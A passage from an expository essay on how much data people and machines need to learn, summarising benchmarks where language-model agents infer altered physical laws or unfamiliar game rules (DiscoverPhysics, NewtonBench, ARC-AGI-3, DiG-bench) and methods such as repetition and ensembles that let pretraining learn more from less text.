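| Inductive bias probe | Similar answers for physically similar situations across many new tasks | By storing examples in the right variables |
| Formula for predicted forces | The correct formula in every sample | By copying the nearest examples in the right variables |
| Linear probe | A weighted sum of activations gives the force | By representing the force without using it in new tasks |
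| Video outside the training range | Correct motion at new speeds and sizes | By using a narrower rule that holds in the cases tested |
| Surprise or probability | A preference for possible events over impossible ones | By recognising familiar kinds of motion |

The test on video outside the training range comes closest to what step 3 predicts. But its standard, reasonable predictions in any situation, is too strict if taken literally, because even Newton's law of gravitation would fail it. A fairer test would measure how far beyond its training data a learner can predict, and whether a learner that represents forces can predict further beyond that data than one that fits ellipses to the same orbits.

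## Can language models discover unfamiliar physical laws by experiment?

When Vafa and colleagues gave three language models a fixed list of planetary positions and forces, the models mostly failed to recognise Newton's law in it. A scientist in doubt would run another experiment, and other researchers have since let language models do so in simulated worlds whose laws differ from ours. They call such a model an agent because it works in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. These tests can show how much task data a pretrained model needs to find a law that does not hold in our world, but not whether a machine could learn physics from little data overall, because the agents have already learned from an enormous amount of data in pretraining.

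### Twenty-two worlds with altered physics

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 simulated worlds in which particles push or pull on one another. In one world, the force fades exponentially with distance. In others, invisible particles exert a force, a steady push drives everything in one direction, or the force alternates between attraction and repulsion. The agent is told that the laws may differ from ours, but not how.

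The agent has up to 16 rounds. In each round, it sets the starting positions and velocities of test particles (and in some worlds their masses or charges) and chooses when to measure them. The simulator returns their positions with 5% random noise. The agent can also propose a formula and have a fitting program find its constants. At the end, it submits a written explanation and a short program that predicts how particles move.

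Passing requires the program's squared error on new particles to be less than 10% of the variation in their positions. A second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, must also score the explanation at least 9 out of 10, using a marking scheme that experts wrote for that world. The second condition matters because accurate predictions can come from the wrong law, as they did for the network that fitted ellipses to orbits.

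### From first experiment to submitted law

In the oscillator world, a fixed particle acts on a movable one with a force that changes over time. In one run OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recovered the law as

acceleration towards the fixed particle = 0.8 × (p₁/p₂) × cos(πt/2) ÷ r

where p₁ is the strength of the fixed particle, p₂ is the inertia of the movable one, r is the distance between them and t is the time. The force attracts at time 0, vanishes at time 1, repels just as strongly at time 2 and attracts again at time 4.

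Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved this world in four rounds:

1. It released particles from several places and measured them at several times. Their velocities rose and fell.
2. It measured again over much longer times to find the frequency.
3. It concluded that the force depended on time and asked the fitting program to test a formula of that kind.
4. The formula fitted well, so it submitted the law.

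The same model failed in another run with the same instructions. Its first measurements suggested a steady force proportional to 1/r, and it then measured over very short times. After an error stopped the fitting program, the model chose even shorter times. It submitted the steady law in round 5, with 11 rounds unused.

Short measurements could hardly have revealed the mistake, just as short drops hid air resistance in the falling-ball example. In the first 0.2 units of time, the force weakens by about 5%, which changes the distance a particle moves by less than 1%. A measurement at time 2 would have shown the force pointing the other way.

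### What eleven models achieved

Wiemann and colleagues ran each model five times in every world. The table gives the average explanation score, the typical prediction error relative to the variation in positions, and the share of worlds passed.

| Model | Explanation (0 to 1) | Prediction error | Passed in one attempt | Passed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
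| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.23 | 3.1 | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.22 | 1.6 | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.10 | 14.1 | 0% | 0% |

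The best model passed half the worlds if one success in five attempts counts as a pass, but only about a quarter on a single attempt. The difference matters in real research, where there is no answer key to show which attempt succeeded.

When the models succeeded, they needed very little task data. In a world where attraction falls as 1/r, Claude Opus 4.7 found the law with 14 recorded trajectories. GPT-5.5 gave better explanations than Opus when both had two, four or eight rounds, but its explanations barely improved after the fourth round. Opus kept improving and overtook it at 16 rounds. Both models did better with experiments they designed than with randomly placed particles, whereas the open models did about equally well with either.

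The two best models failed every attempt in four of the 11 worlds that Wiemann and colleagues have made public. One of these four worlds contained 30 fixed particles of three hidden kinds. Two kinds attracted with different strengths, and the third repelled. All ten runs, five by each model, ended with a law in which every particle had the same strength. Neither model released a test particle close to just one fixed particle, which would have measured that particle's strength directly.

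In another of these worlds, ten invisible particles pulled on the visible ones. No model proposed their existence in any run. In one run, Opus measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could explain and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. Opus could fit formulas to the objects in its data, but explaining this acceleration required proposing objects that were not in the data.

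Some failures had little to do with discovery. In a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct law, but their programs gave wrong answers when a particle passed straight through the centre. Wiemann and colleagues had Opus 4.7 sort the 50 runs in which it or GPT-5.5 predicted badly. It attributed nine of GPT-5.5's 20 failures to never considering the right kind of law and eight to numerical problems like this. It attributed eight of its own 30 failures, the largest group, to experiments that couldn't distinguish between rival explanations.

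### Altered versions of known laws

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) sets 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. Each task changes a known law, so an agent that recited the original would be wrong. For example, an agent might choose two masses and a distance, receive the force between them, and have to find how gravity in the task differs from Newton's law. In harder tasks the law is part of a larger system, so the agent has to infer it from indirect measurements.

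Zheng and colleagues found that language models had a "clear but fragile" ability to discover laws, which declined steeply as systems became more complex. According to a summary of *NewtonBench* on the website Paper Notes, GPT-5 did best, recovering the right formula in 75.9% of tasks overall but only 40.3% of those with complex systems. Access to a code interpreter could make the more capable models worse, because they stopped exploring too early and refined a mediocre formula.

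Zheng and colleagues also call the models extremely sensitive to noise. Second-hand accounts differ on the size of the effect. The Paper Notes summary gives a loss of 12% to 16% at a noise level of 0.0001, while Wiemann and colleagues write that minimal noise halved performance. Either would be a serious weakness in a laboratory, where errors of 1% are common.

NewtonBench also doesn't test whether an agent can work out which variables matter. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which uses NewtonBench as a test, notes that the agent already knows them. Most of the law-finding programs had the same help, but an agent in the worlds with hidden particles does not.

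### Exploring without a task

In both of these tests, the agent knows there is a law to find. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this help too. In their system, LongChang, an agent is invited to explore a simulated room with balls and boxes for up to 100 turns. It can push, throw and hold objects and build simple devices such as pendulums. Fourteen scenes each have one altered law, and a fifteenth has ordinary physics. The instructions don't mention altered laws or ask the agent to look for any.

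A discovery counts only if the agent's final report states the law correctly, including when it applies, and the agent's experiments support every claim in the report. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, met both conditions in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did.

In one scene a force drives a red ball north, but any push or throw pauses the force for ten clock counts. When the red ball unexpectedly started moving, GPT-6 Astra postponed its planned test, timed the delay and found the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash recorded a similar restart but continued with its original plan.

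In another scene, balls changed colour when they collided. A red ball and a blue ball might have swapped colours, or the collision might have turned red to blue and blue to red. GPT-6 Astra collided two red balls. Both stayed red, as they would if balls swapped colours, whereas the other rule would have turned both blue.

Some models that scored 0% partly succeeded. Claude Opus 5 stated the law correctly in 16.7% of its runs, close to GPT-6 Astra's 19.0%, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. GPT-6 Astra passed that check 97.6% of the time, and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 38.1%. No other company's model passed it more than 19% of the time. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also an OpenAI model, so although the gap may be real, a judge from another developer should confirm it before anyone concludes that only one model can make discoveries.

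Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra an explicit task, a warning that laws might differ and a clue for each scene. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6%, so noticing something odd was only part of the difficulty. Allowing up to 500 turns did not help, because the model still stopped after about 40. Taking away its ability to build devices reduced the discovery rate to 4.8%.

Models also reported laws that weren't there. In the scene with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36.1% of all reports for false claims of altered laws or unsupported explanations. DeepSeek's model, for example, reported that a grey tile had less friction because a ball rolled further on it, although the ball was already moving before each push.

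### What scaffolding adds

Mistakes like this seem to be common. Ríos-García and colleagues examined traces, the records of an agent's reasoning and actions, in eight scientific fields. According to Wiemann and colleagues, they found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief because evidence refuted it in only 26%, even when the agents reached correct answers. A correct law is therefore weak evidence that an agent reasoned its way to it. The findings also suggest that some failures come from poor use of the data, which more data would not fix.

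Scaffolding, the software around a language model that organises its work, can enforce some of the missing discipline. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffolding that has the agent record whether each observation supports or conflicts with each hypothesis. The agent then compares four new hypotheses at a time and reviews the whole record before submitting an answer. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on NewtonBench, this reduced the share of runs in which the agent recognised conflicting evidence but didn't revise its belief from 15.7% to 9.5%, and raised accuracy from 46.6% to 60.9%.

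Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, leaves much less to the language model. His program works in a loop:

1. Fit each candidate model to the data so far and weight it by how well it explains them. Models flexible enough to fit almost anything receive less weight.
2. Choose the experiment whose result the candidates disagree about most.
3. Run it and check how well the best candidate predicts new results.
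4. If the error is too large, ask a language model for new candidates.

In the oscillator world, this method would compare a steady force with an oscillating one and choose to measure near time 2, where the two hypotheses predict opposite forces. But it would do so only if the language model had suggested an oscillating force as a candidate. If every candidate were steady, comparing them might never lead the program to take long measurements.

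Murphy tested the method using 25 experiments for chemical reactions, 6 for blood glucose and 10 for a simulated nerve cell. Each glucose and nerve-cell experiment recorded a series of measurements, so there were more data points than experiments. He reports errors for three example reactions after 15 experiments. For a standard enzyme reaction, his program's error was 0.002, compared with 0.011 for *LLM-AutoSciLab*. For one that also involved an inhibitor and temperature, it was 0.033 compared with 0.750. For the third, his program chose the wrong formula and did worse, with an error of 0.115 compared with 0.018. The comparison suggests that well-chosen experiments can reduce the task data needed, but Murphy judges models by how well they predict new experiments, not by whether they recover the true mechanism.

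*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) reduces the data needed in another way, by carrying lessons from one run to the next. After each batch of runs, a language model writes short notes on what worked and what went wrong, and later runs receive the most useful notes in their input. The model's weights never change. In a set of puzzles about hitting a target with a catapult, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11% when it could experiment but had no notes, and 83% with notes. The average number of turns per puzzle fell from 23.1 to 12.5. The notes came from earlier practice puzzles, so the saving is only in data from the new puzzles.

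Chandra and colleagues also tried two DiscoverPhysics worlds with Claude Sonnet 5. With the notes, its average explanation score rose from 0.52 to 0.85 in the oscillator world and from 0.58 to 0.92 in one with a ring of particles. But the notes apparently came from earlier runs in the same world, so they may have contained the law. Undistilled records of past runs were enough to raise the oscillator score to 0.82. In that world at least, most of the improvement may have come from remembering an answer rather than running better experiments.

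### Discovery or recall?

Pretraining may have taught an agent which law holds in our world, or many kinds of law that could hold in some world. Testing the agent in altered worlds prevents it from succeeding by recalling the real law, which is usually wrong there, but does much less to prevent it from drawing on its knowledge of possible kinds of law.

Many of the DiscoverPhysics worlds use ideas that physicists have written about for decades, including dark matter, an ether, extra dimensions and an expanding universe. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that the worlds are unusual but not genuinely new. An agent that already knows these ideas can need only a few observations to pick a law from a short list of candidates, but it learned those candidates from an enormous amount of text. This account also fits GPT-5.5's most common failure, which was never considering the right kind of law.

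The marking may also reward familiar vocabulary. In one world, the force comes from a modified form of the usual equation for gravity, known as a fractional Laplacian. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law with a constant of about 0.16 and predicted new particles almost perfectly. The judge gave its explanation 5 out of 10 for missing the fractional Laplacian. In two dimensions, one setting of that equation gives an exact inverse-square force with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. Wiemann and colleagues mention this analytic value for this world. If they used that setting, Qwen3.5 found the right law and lost marks for not describing it as a fractional Laplacian.

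Keeping 11 worlds private stops developers from training on the answers, but it cannot show what a model had already read about similar physics. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), an earlier study of language models on altered tasks, notes that nobody can be certain how rare a given alteration is in pretraining data. In *PhysGym*, Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) address prior knowledge more directly by varying how much of it the agent receives about each problem. This can show how much an agent relies on hints in the problem, but it cannot remove what the model learned in pretraining.

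### Newer models and people

Yu and colleagues later tested a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, on DiscoverPhysics. Within three attempts, it passed 18.2% of worlds on its own and 36.4% with their scaffolding. These percentages fit a set of 11 worlds, so they aren't directly comparable with the results for all 22. The scaffolding also reduced the model's prediction error tenfold, but its average explanation score fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

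Meta's Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters, scored 66.5% on NewtonBench without scaffolding and 72.1% with it. On the hardest tasks with complex systems, it scored 12.5% without scaffolding and 16.7% with it. Muse Glimmer is a smaller model than GPT-6 Astra, so its scores don't show how Astra would do. Astra's results in LongChang come from a different test, in which it had to decide for itself that there was something to discover.

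Wiemann and colleagues did not test people, and the main LongChang results compare only language models. Without human scores, we can't tell whether an agent that passes a quarter of the worlds in one attempt is far behind a physics student or well ahead of one. A fair comparison would give the person and the agent the same 16 rounds and the same fitting program, and would account for how much physics the person had studied. Games with unfamiliar rules make such comparisons easier because players don't need a physics degree.

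## How quickly do people and machines learn the rules of new games?

A person and a program can start a new video game with the same screen, the same few buttons and no instructions. Each button press produces an observation, so researchers can count the task data each uses. They cannot equalise lifetime data. An adult has handled objects for decades, and a language model has read trillions of words, many of them about games.

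Several of these comparisons use games written in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). A short VGDL file defines a game by listing its kinds of object, what happens when two kinds touch, and how the player wins or loses. In Bait, for example, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key that opens the exit.

### EMPA: reasoning about possible rules

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA (Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), a program that learns such games by working out their rules, much as Lake and colleagues had recommended. EMPA expresses the rules in a subset of VGDL, which covers whether an object moves by itself, how fast it goes, what happens on contact (pushing, destroying or picking up, for instance) and what ends the game. EMPA also receives a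 list of the objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to find them in a picture.

The program repeats four steps:

1. It scores possible sets of rules using Bayes' rule. The probability of a set is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability that those rules would have produced what EMPA has seen.
2. It looks for kinds of object that it has never seen touch, and makes it a goal to bring them together.
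3. It uses the most probable set of rules as a simulator and searches for actions that lead to a win, a subgoal or an informative contact.
4. It acts, observes the result and updates the probabilities.

Suppose a grey square might block the player, move when pushed, disappear or kill the player, and EMPA initially assigns each rule a probability of 25%. The player then walks into the square, and the square moves one place. Only the rule that the square moves when pushed predicts this, so a single contact raises that rule's probability to almost 100%.

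With ten kinds of object, the vocabulary can describe more than 3.6 × 10^37 games, so identifying one takes about 125 bits. EMPA can still learn quickly because the rules come in separate parts. Ten kinds of object form only 45 pairs of different kinds, and one contact may be enough to show what happens when two kinds touch.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. They measured learning efficiency as

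(levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels of a game in 500 steps has an efficiency score of 0.01. One who wins four of them in 100,000 steps scores 0.000032, about 300 times less. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it was more efficient than people on about two-thirds. DDQN, a reinforcement learner that starts with no knowledge of games, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In the game Bait, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and hadn't won the others after a million steps.

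Most people finished a game within 1,000 actions, at which point DDQN is still choosing actions at random. Tsividis and colleagues therefore use DDQN to estimate how much human-like knowledge and planning improve learning efficiency, not as a serious account of how people learn. They put the improvement at up to a thousandfold in games like these. EMPA also needed to choose its own data well. When they replaced its search for informative contacts with random exploration, it failed badly in games that require several steps in the right order before any reward.

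Once EMPA had a game's rules, it could win new levels with quite different layouts, as step 3 predicts. But its vocabulary came from the language the games were written in, so the true rules were always among its candidates. SINDy had the same advantage when its list of terms included the right ones. EMPA needs little task data and almost no lifetime data because people supplied most of what it would otherwise have to learn.

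### Reason to Play: people against language models

Nobody writes such a vocabulary into a language model, though the model may pick up something similar from pretraining. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working before they answer. Five came from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family and three from DeepSeek. They compared the models with 32 adults who had learned the games while lying in a brain scanner. Each person played six games with nine levels each, with 60 seconds per level. Botos and colleagues count twelve games because two groups played six each, but the groups had five games in common, so there were only seven different ones.

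The models received text describing each object's colour and position, the score and what the player was carrying, instead of a picture. A key might appear only as "orange", so its name did not reveal its purpose. A model could reread its earlier observations and reasoning throughout a game, but its weights never changed, so it learned about the game only in context.

In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 played a game based on *Zelda* with instructions that listed only the possible actions. Before its first move it wrote about 12,000 characters, mostly about which object it controlled. It chose "up", saw the dark blue object move up and concluded that it controlled that one. It then planned a route to the other two objects and won after about 33 steps. After winning, it inferred that the goal was to collect the orange object and take it to the green one. Later it died after stepping onto a gold object.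 It noted that gold might suggest treasure, but considered that the object might be an enemy.

Botos and colleagues compared speeds by counting the steps each player took to win each level for the first time. They then used the earth mover's distance to measure how far each program's distribution of steps was from the human one. If each distribution is a heap of sand, this is the average distance the sand has to move to turn one heap into the other. They used a logarithmic scale, so the distance reflects ratios. If a program took exactly twice as many steps as people on every level, its distance would be 0.69 in natural logarithms.

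| Learner | Distance from people, steps to first win | Median steps for a later win on the same level |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest language model | 0.28 | 45 to 88 across the eight models |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 189 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | 40 |

In natural logarithms, 0.28 corresponds to a factor of about 1.3, 0.49 to 1.6 and 3.07 to about 22. The other language models scored between 0.28 and 0.65. EfficientZero, a reinforcement learner that plans with a learned model of the game, has the largest distance partly because its total includes practice on easier warm-up levels.

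These distances cover only levels that a player eventually won. DeepSeek V4-Pro learned at close to human speed on the levels it won, but it won at most 55% of all levels, compared with 75% for people.

The solve rates depend on which levels are counted. The main results count every level of every game. By that measure, DeepSeek V3.2 won 65%, the most of any language model, and the smallest Qwen model won 11%. But a model had to win each level twice in a row before it could try the next, so one hard level could keep it from reaching any later ones, whereas people moved on after a minute whether they had won or not. An appendix gives DeepSeek V3.2 an average of 87% and people 76%. That average seems to leave out levels the model never reached, which raises its score if the later levels are harder. So the results don't establish whether the best model played better or worse than the average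 person.

The models also had some help. In the main experiment, their instructions described how grid games generally work and gave hints about discovering rules. Their input was text, so they didn't have to interpret a picture. EMPA had more help, because it was given the language the rules are written in and a simulator for it.

After a first win, people usually won the same level again in far fewer steps, while most of the language models improved less. Some models repeated their winning route exactly, including detours, even after describing a shorter one in their reasoning. This happened less in the larger Qwen models and hardly at all in the DeepSeek models, so it seems to be an avoidable weakness of learning in context.

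Switching off written reasoning cut the share of levels DeepSeek V3.2 won from 65% to 18%, even though its input still included all its past observations and actions. To win more levels, the model had to use computation to work out what that data meant.

### ARC-AGI-3: counting every action

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built the third version of his puzzles around efficient learning, in line with his definition of intelligence. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the player isn't told the goal. The first level of each game is easy, and later ones combine the rules the player has met so far.

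For each level an AI completes, it scores

(actions people needed ÷ actions the AI needed)²

The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished it. If that baseline is 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 40 scores about 6%. An AI scores zero on a level it fails, and the extra credit for beating people is capped. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the score and the last a third. An AI that matches people on the first three levels and fails the rest therefore scores 40%. Time spent thinking doesn't affect the score. The score therefore measures how much data an AI needs within the game, but not how much computing it uses or how much data it learned from beforehand.

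The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. So some newcomers can solve each game, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

Scores rose very quickly in 2026:

| Date | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
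| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider's context management | 99.9% |

The two results for GPT-6 Astra come from different harnesses, the software that passes the game to a model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense long conversations. On the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra finished about 3.7 times faster and used about half as many tokens with OpenAI's features.

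Neither harness gives the model any information about the games. OpenAI's features mainly keep the model from losing its earlier work. With them, Astra scored 96.7% even with no reasoning effort, compared with 62.7% for its best run without them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports often compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the standard harness. Chollet considers general features fair if developers did not make them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

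In tests at the benchmark's release, a harness built for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. People had supplied much of the strategy in that harness.

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. The page doesn't give a harness beside each score, so these scores shouldn't be compared with the 62.7%. Smaller models remain far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, where a solver infers a rule from a few fixed examples, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, where it has to find out for itself what it needs to know.

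With OpenAI's context features, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished.

Astra's notes are some evidence against step 2, which says that machines fit patterns instead of inferring rules. ARC Prize found that the notes used a compact algebraic shorthand to record objects, their positions and how they interacted. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Such notes could in principle misrepresent how the model chose its moves, but it also won unfamiliar levels in very few actions, which would be hard to do without working out something close to the rules.

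### DiG-bench: harder rules in plain text

Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) wrote 70 games for *DiG-bench* to test discovery without pictures. The player sees only a short string of text, often a single line, and has to find both the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, the player can build a bridge, but it is too short to cross a triple barrier unless the player stands on a particular symbol while building, which makes the bridge three times as long. Many games have a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up steps, and the score does not depend on the number of steps, so there is no penalty for exploring.

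Battleday and colleagues also rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text, keeping the logic as close as they could. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level. It took a mean of 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, but the medians were almost the same, at 24 and 23. The same model had scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 at its release. This suggests that much of its difficulty came from seeing and reasoning about a grid, or from the test conditions, rather than from needing more observations to infer a rule. But five games are a small sample, and some of the spatial logic could not be reproduced in text.

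The ARC Prize Foundation argued that perception was not the obstacle, because Claude Opus 4.6 could nearly solve one game from the same frames once it had a hand-built strategy. But the strategy may have helped the model interpret the frames as well as find the rules, so this result doesn't rule out perception as the obstacle.

DiG-bench's own games were much harder for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which won 18 of the 70. It won 69 when Battleday and colleagues gave it a short description of each game's rules, without advice on strategy, so most of its earlier losses came from failing to discover the rules. On levels that both it and people won, it averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49. Like the speeds in *Reason to Play*, those figures leave out the levels where the model never found the rule.

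Claude Opus 5 did best, winning 50 games. Between them, the eight models won 57 different games, but only 9 of the 20 in the two hardest tiers. Software that let models write code and manage their own notes did not clearly improve results on those 20. One such system, built around Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games but did no better than Opus 5 alone on DiG-bench's hardest games.

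For each of the 70 games, at least one person won on their first attempt. Many of the players came from puzzle communities, and some played for over an hour with pen and paper. Most models had one attempt at each game, so the results compare the most successful person with a single run of a model. Battleday and colleagues sorted the games into tiers by how difficult they were for machines, which partly explains the machines' low scores in the hardest tiers. Their tests ended in August, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

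### Little task data after a great deal of pretraining

Together, these results are good evidence that a heavily pretrained model can learn from very little task data. In some games, language models found the rules in about as many steps as people, and the best ones later needed fewer. The results remove much of the support for step 1 if it refers to task data in games of this kind, but they don't affect that support if it refers to lifetime data.

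Learning theory predicts this, because a learner that already has the right concepts needs fewer observations. Pretraining can give a language model concepts such as keys, doors, enemies and pushing, much as Tsividis and colleagues gave EMPA its vocabulary by hand. Existing methods can already master a game in a few hundred steps. To improve on them, a new learner would have to do the same with much less prior data, or learn kinds of rules that pretraining does not cover.

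Shallow learning seems unlikely to produce a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, because a model must combine rules in the later levels, which count most, and use about as few actions as people do. Some learning in context may still be shallow, since the models that repeated their winning routes, including the detours, seem to have remembered what worked without using everything they knew about why. A stronger objection is that the games provide unusually clean evidence. They are deterministic, so a rule seen once will hold every time, whereas language models did much worse on NewtonBench when the measurements contained even slight noise.

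Another reply is that such learning does not last unless some software saves it. Even within one game, Astra's best score fell by 37 percentage points when it could keep only its own notes. Astra's results also show that good software can largely solve this problem over the length of a game. Months of work on a job would be a much harder test, and Battleday and colleagues had the impression that Gemini got worse as its record of a single game grew longer.

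There is more evidence for the objection that models depend on familiar kinds of rule. The ARC Prize Foundation warns that a developer could generate millions of practice tasks that resemble a benchmark and train a model on its successful solutions, which would remove most of the need to adapt to anything new. It believes this happened, deliberately or not, with the first two versions of its puzzles. Gemini 3 once used the puzzles' colour numbering in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 differ in kind from the public ones, but developers could still train on many other games. Battleday and colleagues suspect that developers now train their models in so many practice environments that many short games fall between examples the models have already seen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and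 GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 did well on private puzzles in the style of the video game *The Witness* when they used common mechanics, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 on less familiar combinations.

People also depend on familiar rules, as Dubey and colleagues found when they disguised the objects in a platform game. Opus 5 won 50 games that Battleday and colleagues had written from scratch, so familiarity need not mean recall of a particular game. The argument depends on how far a learner can go beyond the kinds of rule it already knows. In mid-2026, keen human puzzle-solvers with plenty of time could still go further than the models in DiG-bench's hardest games.

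## How can machines learn from less data, and what does it cost?

Language models can learn a new game in a few hundred steps, but only after pretraining on trillions of words. Reducing the amount of pretraining data is a separate problem, and people disagree about how much progress researchers have made on it. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel doubts that training sample efficiency has improved much in the last few years and thinks developers have mostly added more and better data. His evidence is indirect. The research organisation Epoch AI reported that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can copy a company's data, but not its training methods, by querying its public model, so Patel infers that data explain most of the progress.

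Developers had little reason to save data while new text was plentiful, but that is changing. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold each year. At those rates, five years would bring 16% more text and about 1,000 times more compute. Most recent methods for saving data therefore use more compute to try to learn more from each word.

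### Reading the same text again

The simplest method is to train on the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how quickly repetition loses its value. One model with 8.7 billion parameters read 44 billion tokens four times. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that read 178 billion different tokens once.

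They adapted the Chinchilla law so that each repeat counts for a little less than the one before:

effective data = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes are equivalent to about 3.7U tokens of fresh text, and 16 passes to about 10.5U. More passes can't raise the total above 16U. By this formula, repeating the 200 million words a person encounters by adulthood could never be equivalent to more than about 3.2 billion words of fresh text, while the leading language models train on at least 10 trillion.

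Repetition can also do harm, which the formula ignores. Some models that made 44 passes got worse midway through training because they overfitted, meaning they learned details of the training text that did not carry over to new text. Getting the best results from 100 million unique tokens also took about 7,000 times as much compute as the usual single pass with a small model.

Kim and colleagues found that they could avoid much of this overfitting by tuning weight decay. Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at each training step, so that among networks that fit the text, training favours those with smaller weights. Developers usually set it at 0.1, but with only 200 million tokens of text, the largest models did best at 3.2. With weight decay tuned, larger models kept doing better instead of starting to overfit.

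### Averaging many models

Kim and colleagues did better still with ensembles, in which several networks learn the same text from different random starting points and a program averages their predictions. Together, three networks of 300 million parameters each beat the estimated limit for a single network of any size. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match an ensemble with unlimited numbers of networks of unlimited size. That figure is extrapolated from a small number of runs and describes a limit that no real ensemble can reach. They also trained one small network to imitate an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the improvement. Most of the extra compute can therefore go into training, without increasing the compute needed to run the finished model.

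They report a larger data saving, 17.5 times, for mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens of it outperformed a model trained in the usual way on 73 billion. But these models had already gone through general pretraining, so the figure covers only the additional mathematical text.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) announced in March that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total had learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion. In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, raised the saving to 12.9 times. They took the idea from Solomonoff induction, but their version combines neural networks instead of every possible program:

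1. Train a network for two passes while gradually reducing the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. Then save a copy.
2. Raise the learning rate sharply, so that the network moves away from its current solution, and reduce it again over the next two passes. Save another copy and repeat.
3. After the first few rounds, train each new copy partly to match the previous copy's predictions.
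4. Combine the copies, giving most weight to the set that best predicts a small sample of text that none of them has seen.

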